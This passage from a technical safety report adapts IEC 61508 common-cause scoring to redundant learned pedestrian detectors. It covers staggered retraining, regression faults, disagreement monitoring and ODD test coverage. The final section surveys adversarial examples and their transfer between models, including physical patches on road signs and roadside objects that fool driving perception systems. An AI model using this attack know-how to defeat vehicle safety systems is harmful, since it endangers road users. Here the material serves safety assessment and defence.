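Besides the 2 points for staggered maintenance, Annex D gives a logic system another 2.5 if different people maintain the channels at different times.

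### What staggering gains in hardware

Suppose the valves in both channels corrode and stick in March. If the plant tests both every January, the fault stays hidden for ten months. A test of one valve in July would reveal it after four months.

Staggering also makes it less likely that someone repeats a maintenance error. A technician who misreads a calibration sheet may miscalibrate both sensors in one afternoon. If the two jobs are six months apart, staff have time to find the first error before the second job.

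The first benefit is easy to calculate. Take two channels that each fail dangerously and undetected at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, with a test interval T of one year (8,760 hours) and a β of 2%. A fault may occur at any time in the year, so it stays hidden for T/2 on average. The probability that a common cause has disabled both channels when the plant needs them is

βλT/2 = 0.02 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 8.8 × 10⁻⁵

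With staggering, the plant tests one channel every six months, so a shared fault stays hidden for three months on average and the term halves to 4.4 × 10⁻⁵. A guide in the 61508 Association's *Reliability* series gives the general rule of dividing the term by the number of channels, provided that a fault in one channel prompts a test of the others. Otherwise the plant might repair one valve and rely on it alone for six months, unaware that the other is still stuck.

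*Reliability* (2024), the 61508 Association's companion guide on periodic testing, shows that staggering tests also makes independent failures coincide less often. The probability that a channel has failed climbs from zero after one test to λT (failure rate times test interval) just before the next. If the tests coincide, both probabilities peak at the same time, and the average probability that both channels have failed is 4/3 of the square of one channel's average. With evenly staggered tests, the factor is 5/6.

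| Probability that both channels have failed (× 10⁻⁵) | Tests together | Tests six months apart |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 8.76 | 4.38 |
| Independent failures | 2.46 | 1.54 |
| Total | 11.22 | 5.92 |

Contini, Copelli and colleagues (2013), in *IEC 61508*, reached a similar result with separate fault-tree software. For two channels with betas from 1% to 20%, staggering cut the average probability of failure by 44% to 49%. The gain depends on how thorough the test is. In calculations without common causes, the reduction fell from 38% to 16% when the test found only 90% of faults, and to about 2% when it found half.

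The 61508 Association considers it very unusual to test a safety function's inputs in rotation. However, Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, explains that US nuclear plants stagger tests of their emergency diesel generators to keep backup power available, and that an inoperable generator triggers follow-up on the other within 24 hours. Degonish's estimates of the probability that both generators fail to start range from 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ depending on the test scheme assumed, even though they use the same failure records.

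### Why the test interval drops out

As in the fan example, IEC expects many common-cause failures to reach the channels at different times, so a test can find the first failure before the second occurs. But a network with fixed weights has its flaws from the day of release, and the input that triggers them usually reaches both channels together. Suppose two detectors both miss wheelchair users in low light. Neither gets worse between January and July, so a test on the same images gives the same result in both months. The probability of a joint miss depends on how often the vehicle meets wheelchair users in those conditions, and the formula for it contains no T. In the earlier example, the first pair of detectors fails together on 0.25% of inputs, whether the developer tests them monthly or once a decade.

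Testing can still expose an unknown flaw, but whether it does depends on the images in the test set, not on when the test is run. If the test set contains no images of wheelchair users, the developer can run it every week without finding a flaw in how the component handles them.

There is also little reason to alternate the tests. A plant may need to keep one generator available while it tests the other, but a developer can replay recordings through copies of both networks at any time. Testing both networks every six months is better than alternating between them, which tests each only once a year.

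The credit for fast self-tests (the factor Z) also depends on a delay between failures. In one of IEC's examples, two similar channels have an X of 21 and a Y of 23.5. With good self-tests, S_D is 86.5 and β_D is 1%. With a Z of zero, S_D drops to 44.5 and β_D rises to 5%. An assessor can keep Z for the computers but should normally set it to zero for the learned function.

A possible exception is that a pedestrian who walks into shadow may disappear from one detector's output slightly before the other's. This delay deserves credit only if recordings show that it is reliably longer than the vehicle needs to reach a safe state. Stopping from 50 km/h takes about two seconds of hard braking, much longer than a lag of a few video frames.

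### Staggered retraining and release

For a learned channel, the closest equivalent of maintenance is retraining, because that is when people change it. A corrupted label file or a faulty conversion step could damage both networks if the developer updates them together. Waiting between the two updates gives the developer time to notice the damage, but it does nothing about a weakness that both networks already had.

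An update that improves a network's overall accuracy can still introduce new errors. In the TIGARS project on autonomous vehicles, Bloomfield and colleagues trained a network to classify internet traffic as clean or as an attack, then retrained it with twice as much data. Accuracy on 170,603 test items rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network misclassified 784 items that it had previously classified correctly. They called these errors "regression faults".

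The 784 new errors are less than 0.5% of the test set but nearly half of all errors after retraining. The accuracy figures imply about 3,900 errors before retraining and 1,700 after it, so the update fixed about 3,000.

New errors matter more in a redundant system because one channel may have been compensating for the other's weakness. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a camera network that compensates for a certain kind of LiDAR failure until retraining removes that ability. They did not test this, but said their observations could not rule it out. They did find regression faults in ensembles, which combine several networks.

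A calculation shows how the loss could happen. Suppose that in 100,000 encounters with pedestrians, the camera channel misses 2,000, the LiDAR channel misses 1,000 and both miss 100. After an update, the camera channel finds 1,500 of the pedestrians it used to miss, including 75 of the 100 shared misses, but misses 400 that it used to find, including 100 that the LiDAR channel also misses.

Camera misses = 2,000 − 1,500 + 400 = 900

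Joint misses = 100 − 75 + 100 = 125

The camera channel's misses fall by more than half, but the pair's joint misses rise by a quarter. A developer who looked only at the camera channel's accuracy would release this update. The developer should instead rerun the joint test and examine new errors on inputs that the other channel also gets wrong.

Later work has found the same problem, usually called "negative flips", in other models. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers that developers expand to recognise more categories. In one comparison, the new model's error rate on the original categories fell from 25.6% to 22.3%, but 6.1% of the images still went from right to wrong. In another, the paper's training method reduced the share of flips from 9.2% to 6.0%.

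Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open-weight language models on six benchmarks. Across five updates, the new model failed between 2.6% and 55.2% of the questions the old model had answered correctly. One update raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test by 14.2 percentage points, yet the new model failed 24.7% of the questions the old model had answered correctly. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so the rates may not carry over to a pedestrian detector.

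Staggering an update that fixes a known danger leaves the second channel unsafe for longer, for example when both detectors miss a certain type of wheelchair. Each stage also needs its own joint test, because the first pairs a new network with an old one and the second pairs two new ones.

### Comparing the old version with the new

A developer can keep the previous version running as a comparator. The two versions disagree wherever the update has changed the output, for better or worse. In the TIGARS test, they would have disagreed about 3,800 times, and only a fifth of those disagreements would have been new errors. About 900 other errors would have produced no disagreement because both versions were wrong.

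Returning to the old version at every disagreement would therefore have avoided 784 errors and brought back about 3,000. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes more selective methods, which choose between the old and new outputs for each input or combine them. It is hard to know when to trust the old output. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one case, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third. No single warning signal worked best across tasks and updates.

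Running the new version in parallel without giving it control is safer than releasing it immediately. The new version receives live sensor data while the old version drives, and the developer records what the new version would have done. This can reveal regressions and integration faults, such as images arriving in the wrong format, before they can hurt anyone. But the trial covers only the situations that arise during it. If the new version fails in a situation that occurs once in 10,000 hours on average, a 10,000-hour trial has a 63% chance of including that situation. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 30,000 hours, and someone must still notice the error.

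### Disagreement between channels

Comparing the two current channels is the learned equivalent of cross-monitoring, in which each controller checks its neighbour's outputs. It works well when only one channel fails. If the camera channel reports a pedestrian and the LiDAR channel reports an empty road, at least one is wrong, and the vehicle can slow down. But if both channels miss a pedestrian and report an empty road, the monitor finds no disagreement and can't detect the error.

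For outputs that are either right or wrong, the rate of disagreement is

P(disagree) = P(first fails) + P(second fails) − 2 × P(both fail)

Joint failures reduce this rate, so a low rate can be misleading. The two pairs in the earlier worked example have equally accurate detectors:

| Per 10,000 inputs | Same hard inputs | Different hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by each detector | 51 | 51 |
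| Disagreements | 52 | 102 |
| Joint failures without warning | 25 | 0.01 |

The pair that disagrees half as often is far more dangerous. An assessor should accept a low disagreement rate as evidence of safety only if a person or an independent sensor has checked a sample of the cases where the channels agreed.

IEC notes a similar limit for hardware, where cross-monitoring is effective only if the control system keeps changing state or the designer can introduce brief changes. Likewise, if two detectors agree for hours that a motorway is empty, we learn little about how they handle pedestrians.

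A stronger model can serve as the comparator. *AdaptAV* (2026) uses a large model in the cloud to flag poor decisions by the smaller one in the vehicle. In one scene, the larger detector found several important objects that the smaller one missed. Such cases are useful for retraining, but the cloud model cannot flag objects that both models miss.

### When time does matter

The inputs can change even if the weights do not, which is called distribution drift. For example, electric scooters may become common in a city after a developer has trained both detectors. Drift makes the test interval relevant to the calculation again.

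Suppose the share of hard inputs rises steadily from 0.1% to 0.2% over a year. With the detectors from the worked example, the joint failure probability rises from 0.00025 to 0.0005, an average increase of 0.000125. If the developer reviews recent data after six months and retraining restores the original probability, the average increase halves. This is the same T/2 pattern as in hardware, but the developer gets the benefit by checking both channels more often and doesn't need to stagger the checks.

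A change in the disagreement rate can give early warning of drift, especially if one detector copes better than the other. If scooters defeat both equally, the rate may hardly move. Regular reviews therefore need freshly labelled recordings as well as disagreement logs. (Detecting that a vehicle has left its operational design domain is a separate defence.)

### Points for the learned function

The platform can keep its existing points for staggering. For the learned function, the assessor could reword three Annex D items but keep their maximum values, since no data support new ones.

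| Annex D item | Version for the learned function | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered maintenance, with self-tests between channels | The second update waits until the first has passed a joint test and a period of running without control | 2 |
| Different people maintain the channels at different times | Different people prepare the data and run the retraining for each channel, at different times | 2.5 |
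| After a failure, staff find the root cause and inspect similar items | The developer replays every failure of one channel on the other and corrects both if necessary | 1.5 |

The last item transfers best, because one detector's failure is evidence that the other may fail on the same input. Staggered test dates score zero, as does a disagreement monitor by itself. The first item should also score zero if the joint test shows that an update has increased joint failures, however long the developer waited between releases.

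## Scoring environmental qualification: testing across an operational design domain

Passing recognised environmental tests earns 20 points, the most of any single item on the hardware checklist. Such testing counts for even more in the machinery checklist that Festo reproduces, where immunity to electromagnetic interference earns 25 of the 100 points and immunity to influences such as temperature, shock, vibration and humidity earns another 10.

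For a learned function, the closest equivalent is to test the network across the conditions in its operational design domain (ODD).

### Why testing at the limits works for hardware

A laboratory might run a controller at −25 °C and then at 70 °C. If the controller works at both temperatures, the manufacturer publishes them as limits and the plant keeps the cabinet's temperature between them. Qualification helps prevent common-cause failures because channels in one place usually face the same stresses. Hauge and colleagues cite flame detectors in an area exposed to sea spray. If every detector can withstand salt water, their shared location matters much less.

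A few physical stresses cause most of the damage, and instruments can measure all of them. The damage tends to grow with the stress. A solder joint that survives 70 °C will normally survive 40 °C, so passing at the extremes supports a claim about the range between. Vibration is an exception, because a circuit board may shake violently at one frequency and hardly move at frequencies on either side. Engineers therefore sweep the test through the whole frequency range, which is practical because frequency is a single number.

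### What an operational design domain contains

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, a guide to levels of driving automation from the engineering society SAE International. An ODD can restrict the weather, location, time of day and kind of traffic. A shuttle's ODD might be a fixed route in daylight, with no snow and a top speed of 30 km/h.

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, provides a taxonomy for writing such descriptions. It has three main groups of attributes:

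- scenery, such as road types, junctions and lane markings
- environmental conditions, such as rain, fog, light and data connections
- dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle itself

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published its own taxonomy, PAS 1883, in 2020. The 2025 edition, *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide*, drops the content that ISO 34503 replaced and is now guidance on applying that standard. A team should therefore take its attributes from ISO 34503 and use PAS 1883 for examples.

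Under ISO's rules, a broad attribute includes everything beneath it, so an assessor should read a vague description as a very broad claim. A developer who writes "rain" has claimed that the system can handle every intensity of rain. If it can handle only light rain, the description needs a limit, such as less than 2.5 mm an hour.

ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions in which an operator will use the vehicle. It accepts that no practical ODD will cover all of those conditions.

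### From the description to a set of tests

A team combines the conditions listed in the operational design domain (ODD) with the behaviour of other road users to create scenarios, such as a cyclist turning left across a wet junction at dusk. ISO 34503 then requires the team to compare its scenarios with the ODD to find gaps in coverage. The team should also test at the ODD's boundary and outside it, where the vehicle should not start driving itself. The standard doesn't give test procedures for the attributes, so the assessor has to decide how much testing is enough.

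ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation, as when fog hides a pedestrian from a working camera. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Tests drawn from a list of attributes mostly cover known scenarios. To find unknown ones, a team also needs evidence gathered independently of the list, such as data from long periods of ordinary driving.

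ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence, includes a procedure for refining the definition of a network's input space. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies this procedure to a stop-sign detector. He divides the input space into a semantic part, which is the ODD, and a syntactic part, which covers properties of the data such as image size and resolution.

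Hawkins's simplified ODD has six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and how damaged the sign is. Each has three or four levels. The developer must obtain data for every viable combination and show that the detector reaches a mean average precision of 0.90 across all the ranges. People who did not develop the detector assemble the final test set. They include extra images at the extremes and difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

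If the detector meets its requirements in only part of the input space, the developer must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. That team can then ask for more data or a better design, or narrow the ODD. In Hawkins's example, the chosen model met the 0.90 requirement only until simulated haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale. The list of features includes high levels of fog, so the failing range probably lies partly inside the domain the detector had to cover.

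Aviation has a similar procedure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", according to guidance quoted in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into small blocks and checking how much data falls into each, but has not said how complete the coverage must be.

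That wording comes from Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, published in 2024. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a proposed Issue 3, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March 2026. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published a second proposal, for individual areas of aviation. Applicants should therefore expect the requirements to change.

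### Ten attributes with five values each

Suppose a team describes its domain with ten attributes and divides each into five values. The number of combinations is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

At one minute per test, trying each combination once would take about 18.6 years, and passing a single test is weak evidence. A team needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a network fails on fewer than one input in a thousand. Doing that for every combination would take about 29 billion tests. Simulators can run many tests at once, but the team must then show that simulated rain affects the network the same way real rain does.

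A common shortcut is to test every pair of values together at least once. There are only 1,125 pairs here, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them. The tests would include rain with darkness, but might leave out the combination of rain, darkness and worn lane markings.

Hawkins's six features give 1,728 combinations, although some may not be viable. His dataset has about 52,000 images, so an even spread would put about 30 in each combination. If a detector passed on all 30, its true failure rate for that combination could still be nearly 10%. The images also cover 43 classes of sign, so each combination would have fewer than one image per class on average. The developer fills some of the gaps with synthetic images.

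Stefani and colleagues counted every combination of input ranges for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five inputs are the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these inputs into ranges gave 55,296,000 combinations.

They reduced this to 192,000 combinations by ignoring the previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level. Removing encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically or could not reach the same altitude in time left 76,416. Their existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6%. This is unsurprising, since the data came from earlier projects that had not aimed for coverage, but it shows why an assessor should ask which conditions a dataset covers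 as well as how large it is.

Some of the reductions are safer as assumptions about the aircraft's motion than about the network's behavior. Two aircraft that are moving apart will not collide unless one changes course, but a faulty network could advise that change. The system's output also depends on the previous advice, which has nine possible values, yet a combination can count as covered after a test with only one of them. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient, because a single test in a region does not show that the model behaves correctly there.

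Even testing every combination would leave variation within each one, whereas a temperature of 40 °C has no such variation. For example, "pedestrian, dusk, light rain, city street" includes a man in a dark coat, a child behind an umbrella and a woman pushing a bicycle.

### Failures between the tested conditions

A network can pass in clear weather and in heavy rain but fail in drizzle. Developers know that heavy rain is difficult and may collect or generate many images of it, while clear images are already plentiful. Drizzle on a half-dry road creates bright patches and reflections that may be rare in both sets of images. No physical law makes the network's error rate in drizzle fall between its rates in the other two conditions.

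The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that such tests assume the network responds smoothly to inputs between its training examples. Safety depends on that smoothness because nobody can collect data for every possible input, and the report notes that some machine-learning methods have difficulty achieving it.

The rest of the vehicle can also create a weak point in the middle of the range. ISO gives the example of a system with a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. If the vehicle does not register light drizzle as rain, it continues at 70 km/h, and its braking distance is about three times as long as at 40 km/h. Tests in dry weather at 70 km/h and in heavy rain at 40 km/h would both miss this case.

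Attributes that make sense to people may also be poor predictors of a network's errors. The National Academies describe a classifier that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A team that lists "snow" as an attribute might test many bears in snow and find no problem. The error appears only when the team changes the animal and the background separately, for example by testing dogs in snow.

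The 2026 camera and LiDAR measurements by Cao and colleagues show how errors can cluster under ordinary conditions. Both detectors missed far more objects at long range than nearby. An operational design domain (ODD) describes roads, weather and traffic, but a vehicle that stays inside it still encounters objects at every distance.

### Shared qualification as a coupling factor

Two suppliers may build their networks separately but receive the same ODD description and scenario set from the vehicle manufacturer. If these leave out people on scooters, neither supplier will test for them. The omission can reach the training data too. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's guidance also makes the ODD a framework for selecting, collecting and preparing the data used to develop the model.

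Hauge and colleagues list shared procedures as a coupling factor for hardware, for example when one operator calibrates every level transmitter on a vessel. A shared scenario set can couple two networks in the same way.

Hawkins's example may contain such a case. The vehicle is for British roads, but the images come from Germany, where traffic drives on the right. The developer removes signs that Britain does not use, but the six features do not include the direction of travel, which ISO lists as a lane attribute. If a detector's accuracy depends on signs being on the right-hand side of the road, tests based on the six features may not reveal it. A second detector developed from the same data and feature list could have the same weakness.

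Qualification can therefore raise beta while improving both channels. Suppose both detectors always miss people on scooters, who make up 0.1% of inputs and are not mentioned in the ODD description. Each detector also fails on another 0.5% of inputs, independently of the other. Testing and retraining then remove 90% of the independent failures and none of the shared ones.

| Per million inputs | Before qualification | After qualification |
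|---|---|---|
| Failures of each detector | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Joint failures | 1,025 | 1,000 |
| Implied beta | 17% | 67% |

Each detector now fails a quarter as often, but the two still fail together almost as often as before. An assessor who kept the old beta of 17% would predict 255 joint failures per million inputs, about a quarter of the true number.

One remedy is for separate teams to write their own lists of hazardous conditions. The National Academies recommend having several teams develop requirements independently and treating close agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many conditions all the teams missed. If two teams list 40 conditions each and 32 appear on both lists, they have found 48 between them. The estimated total is 40 × 40 / 32 = 50, so about two conditions are on neither list. This estimate assumes that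 the teams miss conditions independently. Knight and Leveson's programmers often made the same mistakes without communicating, so the true number missed is probably higher.

### Keeping the vehicle inside its domain

The case for qualification is stronger when the developer also limits the conditions in which the system operates. If tests show that both networks fail in fog, the developer can exclude fog from the operational design domain and have the vehicle stop driving itself when fog appears. This removes a known shared trigger of failure without improving either network.

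Suppose that the hard inputs for the first pair of detectors in the earlier worked example are all caused by fog, which affects 1% of inputs and makes each detector fail half the time. A separate fog detector catches 95% of these cases early enough for a safe stop, so the pair must still handle fog on 0.05% of inputs. The probability that one channel fails drops from 0.0051 to 0.00035, and the probability that both fail drops from 0.0025 to 0.000125, a twentyfold improvement. Beta falls only from 49% to 36%, because most of the remaining failures occur in fog, which affects both detectors.

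ISO expects the vehicle to compare current conditions with its ODD and to predict when it will leave the ODD, early enough to respond. The vehicle can then prompt a person to take over, switch to a mode with lower performance or bring itself to a safe state. How well this works depends on what the vehicle has to measure. Satellite positioning can show whether the vehicle has left a motorway, and a clock can show whether the sun has set. Fog is harder to detect because the system may need a learned component to recognise it.

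The National Academies warn that an exit detector, which detects when the system has left its operational design domain, will make errors of its own. If it uses the same camera as a pedestrian detector, patchy fog might hide a pedestrian without being obvious enough to trigger a stop. Both channels may also rely on the same exit detector, so a single missed warning leaves both operating in conditions that neither can handle. The assessor should record the exit detector as a shared component and include its miss rate in the calculation.

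An exit detector also won't detect something new inside the domain. The National Academies give the example of a novel kind of vehicle on an ordinary road in good weather, with every listed attribute within its limits. They recommend a separate novelty detector for each learned component, but point out that nobody can check before deployment whether the novelties used to test it resemble those that occur afterward.

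### What the scorer should credit

The platform keeps its 20 points, since computers in a vehicle still face heat and vibration. For the learned function, ODD testing should earn no points towards a lower beta. The assessor should use the results to estimate how often each channel fails, and should use joint tests to estimate how often both fail:

P(both fail) = Σ w_c P(both fail in condition c) + u

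Here w_c is the share of inputs that arrive in condition c. The conditions include any outside the ODD that the exit detector misses. The last term, u, is the probability of a joint failure in an unlisted condition.

The weights matter because coverage tests count rare and common conditions equally. A scenario set might include as many tests in hail as in rain, although the vehicle drives in rain far more often. The assessor can take the weights from driving records in the place where the vehicle will operate.

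The scenario set can't provide a value for u because it contains only listed conditions. A random sample of ordinary driving can bound the rate of all joint failures, including those in unlisted conditions. If neither network's developer chose the sample and it contains 30,000 separate encounters without a joint failure, the 95% upper limit is about one in 10,000 encounters. Whoever labels the encounters must not rely on the ODD list, or the labels could repeat its omissions.

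| Evidence | Where the assessor uses it |
|---|---|
| The hardware has passed environmental tests | Hardware checklist, 20 points |
| One network has passed tests across the ODD | Failure probability of that channel |
| Both networks have run on the same inputs across the ODD | Joint failure probability, from which the learned function's beta follows |
| The exit detector has a measured miss rate | Weights for conditions outside the ODD |
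| Separate teams wrote the ODD descriptions and scenarios | Team item, as part of the point for separate interpretation |

If the developer has tested each network only by itself, the assessor can accept a lower failure probability for each channel but should not reuse a beta from before the tests. Without results from testing the networks together, the cautious choice is a beta of 1, which gives the pair no more credit than its better channel.

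## Adding adversarial examples, a common cause the checklist omits

Testing across an operational design domain covers natural conditions, such as fog and low sun, but people can also create difficult inputs on purpose. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. *Transferability* is the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool other models too.

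Adversarial examples can transfer between models because models trained for the same task often rely on similar features of the data. An alteration that disturbs a shared feature can mislead the second model even if the attacker has never seen its weights. A single adversarial poster at a bus stop could therefore cause both channels of a redundant pair to fail.

### From shared blind spots to shared features

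Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that images altered to fool one network could also fool others with different numbers of layers, or even different training data. In one test, they split 60,000 handwritten digits in half and trained a network on each half. Images that always fooled the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, but this rose to 43% when the researchers strengthened the alterations. Random noise of the same strength caused errors in 2.7% of cases.

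Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained networks on five separate sets of digits. Images altered to fool one network also fooled each of the others at least 49% of the time. They also combined five kinds of model by vote, including a neural network and a decision tree. Images altered to fool only one of them fooled the vote up to 44% of the time.

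Later that year, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested five large image classifiers on 100 photographs that all five recognised. Between 61% and 95% of the photographs altered to fool one network also fooled a second, although fainter alterations transferred poorly. The second network almost never gave the specific wrong answer the researchers wanted unless they built the alteration against several networks at once. This limitation does little to protect a braking function, because missing a pedestrian is dangerous whatever the network reports instead.

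In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far an input must change before a model switches its answer. Two models usually switched at nearly the same point, so an alteration slightly larger than needed to fool one tended to fool the other too. But the team also showed that transfer is not inevitable, by building a version of the digit task in which alterations did not transfer between two simple kinds of model.

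*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known explanation. It proposes that images contain faint patterns that help predict the right answer but that a small alteration can reverse. Networks learn these patterns because training rewards anything predictive, and networks trained on similar data learn similar ones.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that one network mistook, say, a dog for a cat, then labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on this collection classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training, so the faint patterns must carry real information. In a related test of five architectures, those that learned most from such a collection were also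 fooled most often by alterations made for another network. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes.

### Transfer rates in recent tests

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, altered 500 photographs against one classifier and tested them on three classifiers with other architectures. They compared seven methods and two limits on the size of the alteration. The limits allowed each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, to change by up to 4 or 16 steps. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, ran a similar test on five networks that detect faked faces, with a limit of 9 steps.

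Two other studies used real or simulated physical objects. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) placed patterned patches on a simulated bus shelter and billboard. It tested three driving models that describe the scene in words and recommend an action, with five trials for each combination. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) put printed patches on real signs and drove four commercial car models past them.

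| Study | Difference between the models | Alteration | How often it fooled the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | Architecture | Up to 16 steps | 6–72%, depending on the method |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | Architecture | Up to 4 steps | 3–14%, depending on the method |
| Serrano and colleagues | Architecture | Up to 9 steps | 57–90%, depending on the method |
| Fernandez and colleagues | Architecture and pretrained parts | Simulated roadside patch | 58–74% |
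| Wang, Xie and colleagues | Unknown commercial systems | Printed patch on a real sign | 2 of 30 combinations |

How often adversarial examples transfer also depends on the kind of network. In *NAT* (2025), alterations fooled 16 convolutional networks 84% of the time on average, but fooled seven transformers, which process images differently, only 25% of the time. However, an assessor cannot rely on how closely related two networks are to predict transfer. Fernandez and colleagues attribute stronger transfer to related image encoders, but their raw success rates were highest between two models whose encoders they treat as less closely related.

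Recent evidence on the effect of different training data is weaker. Serrano and colleagues report a 67% transfer rate in their "cross-dataset" test, but they changed the test images, and all the detectors had been trained on the same dataset. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) has a better design because it varies the data source, architecture and class balance separately. The digit experiments remain the most direct evidence, and they suggest that training on separate data reduces transfer but does not prevent it.

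How well an adversarial patch made against one pedestrian detector works on others depends a lot on how recent the patch is. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches made against an old detector, YOLO-v2, on newer ones. The newer detectors still found more than 95% of pedestrians with several older patches, but two of them found only 64% and 67% with the strongest new patch.

Results in simulation may also fail to predict physical results. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), a pattern around the vehicle worked best in simulation, but a pattern on the vehicle worked best when printed. The attacks in the earlier *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) consistently fooled one commercial car on real roads. The later test of four car models found an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original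 papers, although one attack worked every time against a particular function.

Wang, Xie and colleagues found one likely reason for the low overall rate. Commercial cars often keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so a patch must hide the sign at every moment the car could detect it. If a patch succeeds 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign throughout only 35% of the time. The same memory makes false signs more dangerous, because a single false detection is enough. If a false sign has a 10% chance of being detected at each of the ten moments, it succeeds 65% of the time.

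### Why no hardware item covers this

The hardware defences rely on the causes of failure not adapting to the design. The path of a flood does not depend on where the designer put the second controller, and heat does not build up in a component because the laboratory failed to test it. Separate rooms, different technologies and environmental tests therefore all reduce the chance of a joint failure. An adversary, however, can study the design, or a similar one, and keep trying inputs in search of one that defeats every channel.

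An assessor can judge the risk of joint failure in ordinary service from how often inputs that defeat both channels arrive. Under attack, the assessor needs to know whether an adversary can create even one such input, however rare it would otherwise be.

Suppose a fleet uses the better pair of detectors from the earlier worked example and meets 500 pedestrians a day at one crossing. At one joint failure per million inputs, the pair would miss a pedestrian there about once in five and a half years. If someone puts up a poster that fools both detectors 60% of the time, the pair will miss 300 pedestrians a day until someone takes the poster down. A test of 30,000 ordinary encounters without a joint failure would not have revealed this weakness, because none of those encounters included the poster.

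### Measured transfer between the two channels

The most direct scoring item is a transfer test on the actual channels. A security team alters inputs to fool the first channel, counts how many also fool the second, and then repeats the test in the other direction, because the transfer rates can differ. In a 2016 test by Liu and colleagues, 89% of images altered to fool the network ResNet-152 fooled another network, GoogLeNet, but only 61% transferred the other way.

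The sheet can award the fraction 1 − ρ of the points for model diversity, where ρ comes from a sample of ordinary inputs. Awarding 1 − t, where t is the transfer rate, would be less reliable because t depends on the testers' skill. Wang, Zheng and colleagues got an average rate of 6.2% with a plain method and 71.9% with a stronger one, on the same networks and with the same limit on the size of the alterations. Even the plain method reached 78.5% when they used a different network to design the alterations. Some of these large alterations may damage the picture enough to confuse any model, but the channels would still fail together.

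A high transfer rate is therefore strong evidence against a pair, but a low rate shows only that the attack methods tried so far did not work. If transfer is high, the assessor should not accept that the second channel protects against attack. Low transfer should earn no points. The record should state the attack methods, the size of the alterations, and whether the team tested with printed objects and on the complete vehicle system.

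Transfer rates can also understate the danger, because an adversary with access to both channels, or to similar models, can design one input against both. Fernandez and colleagues made a single patch for all three of their driving models, and it succeeded 64% to 70% of the time. Attacks still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time against the models' combined predictions.

### Training against shared vulnerability

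The checklist could include an item on training because, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), adversarial examples could not transfer between models that had learned distinct, robust features. A developer might therefore penalise two networks during training whenever the same alteration to an input fools both.

The nearest evidence comes from *adversarial training*, in which a developer adds altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels. Serrano and colleagues trained each detector on inputs altered to fool several architectures. The cross-model attack success rate fell from 68.7% to 14.4% on one set of test images, but only from 55.8% to 54.1% on a second. In *PBCAT* (2025), an object detector trained against patches was almost immune to two kinds of patch made to fool the same detector without that training.

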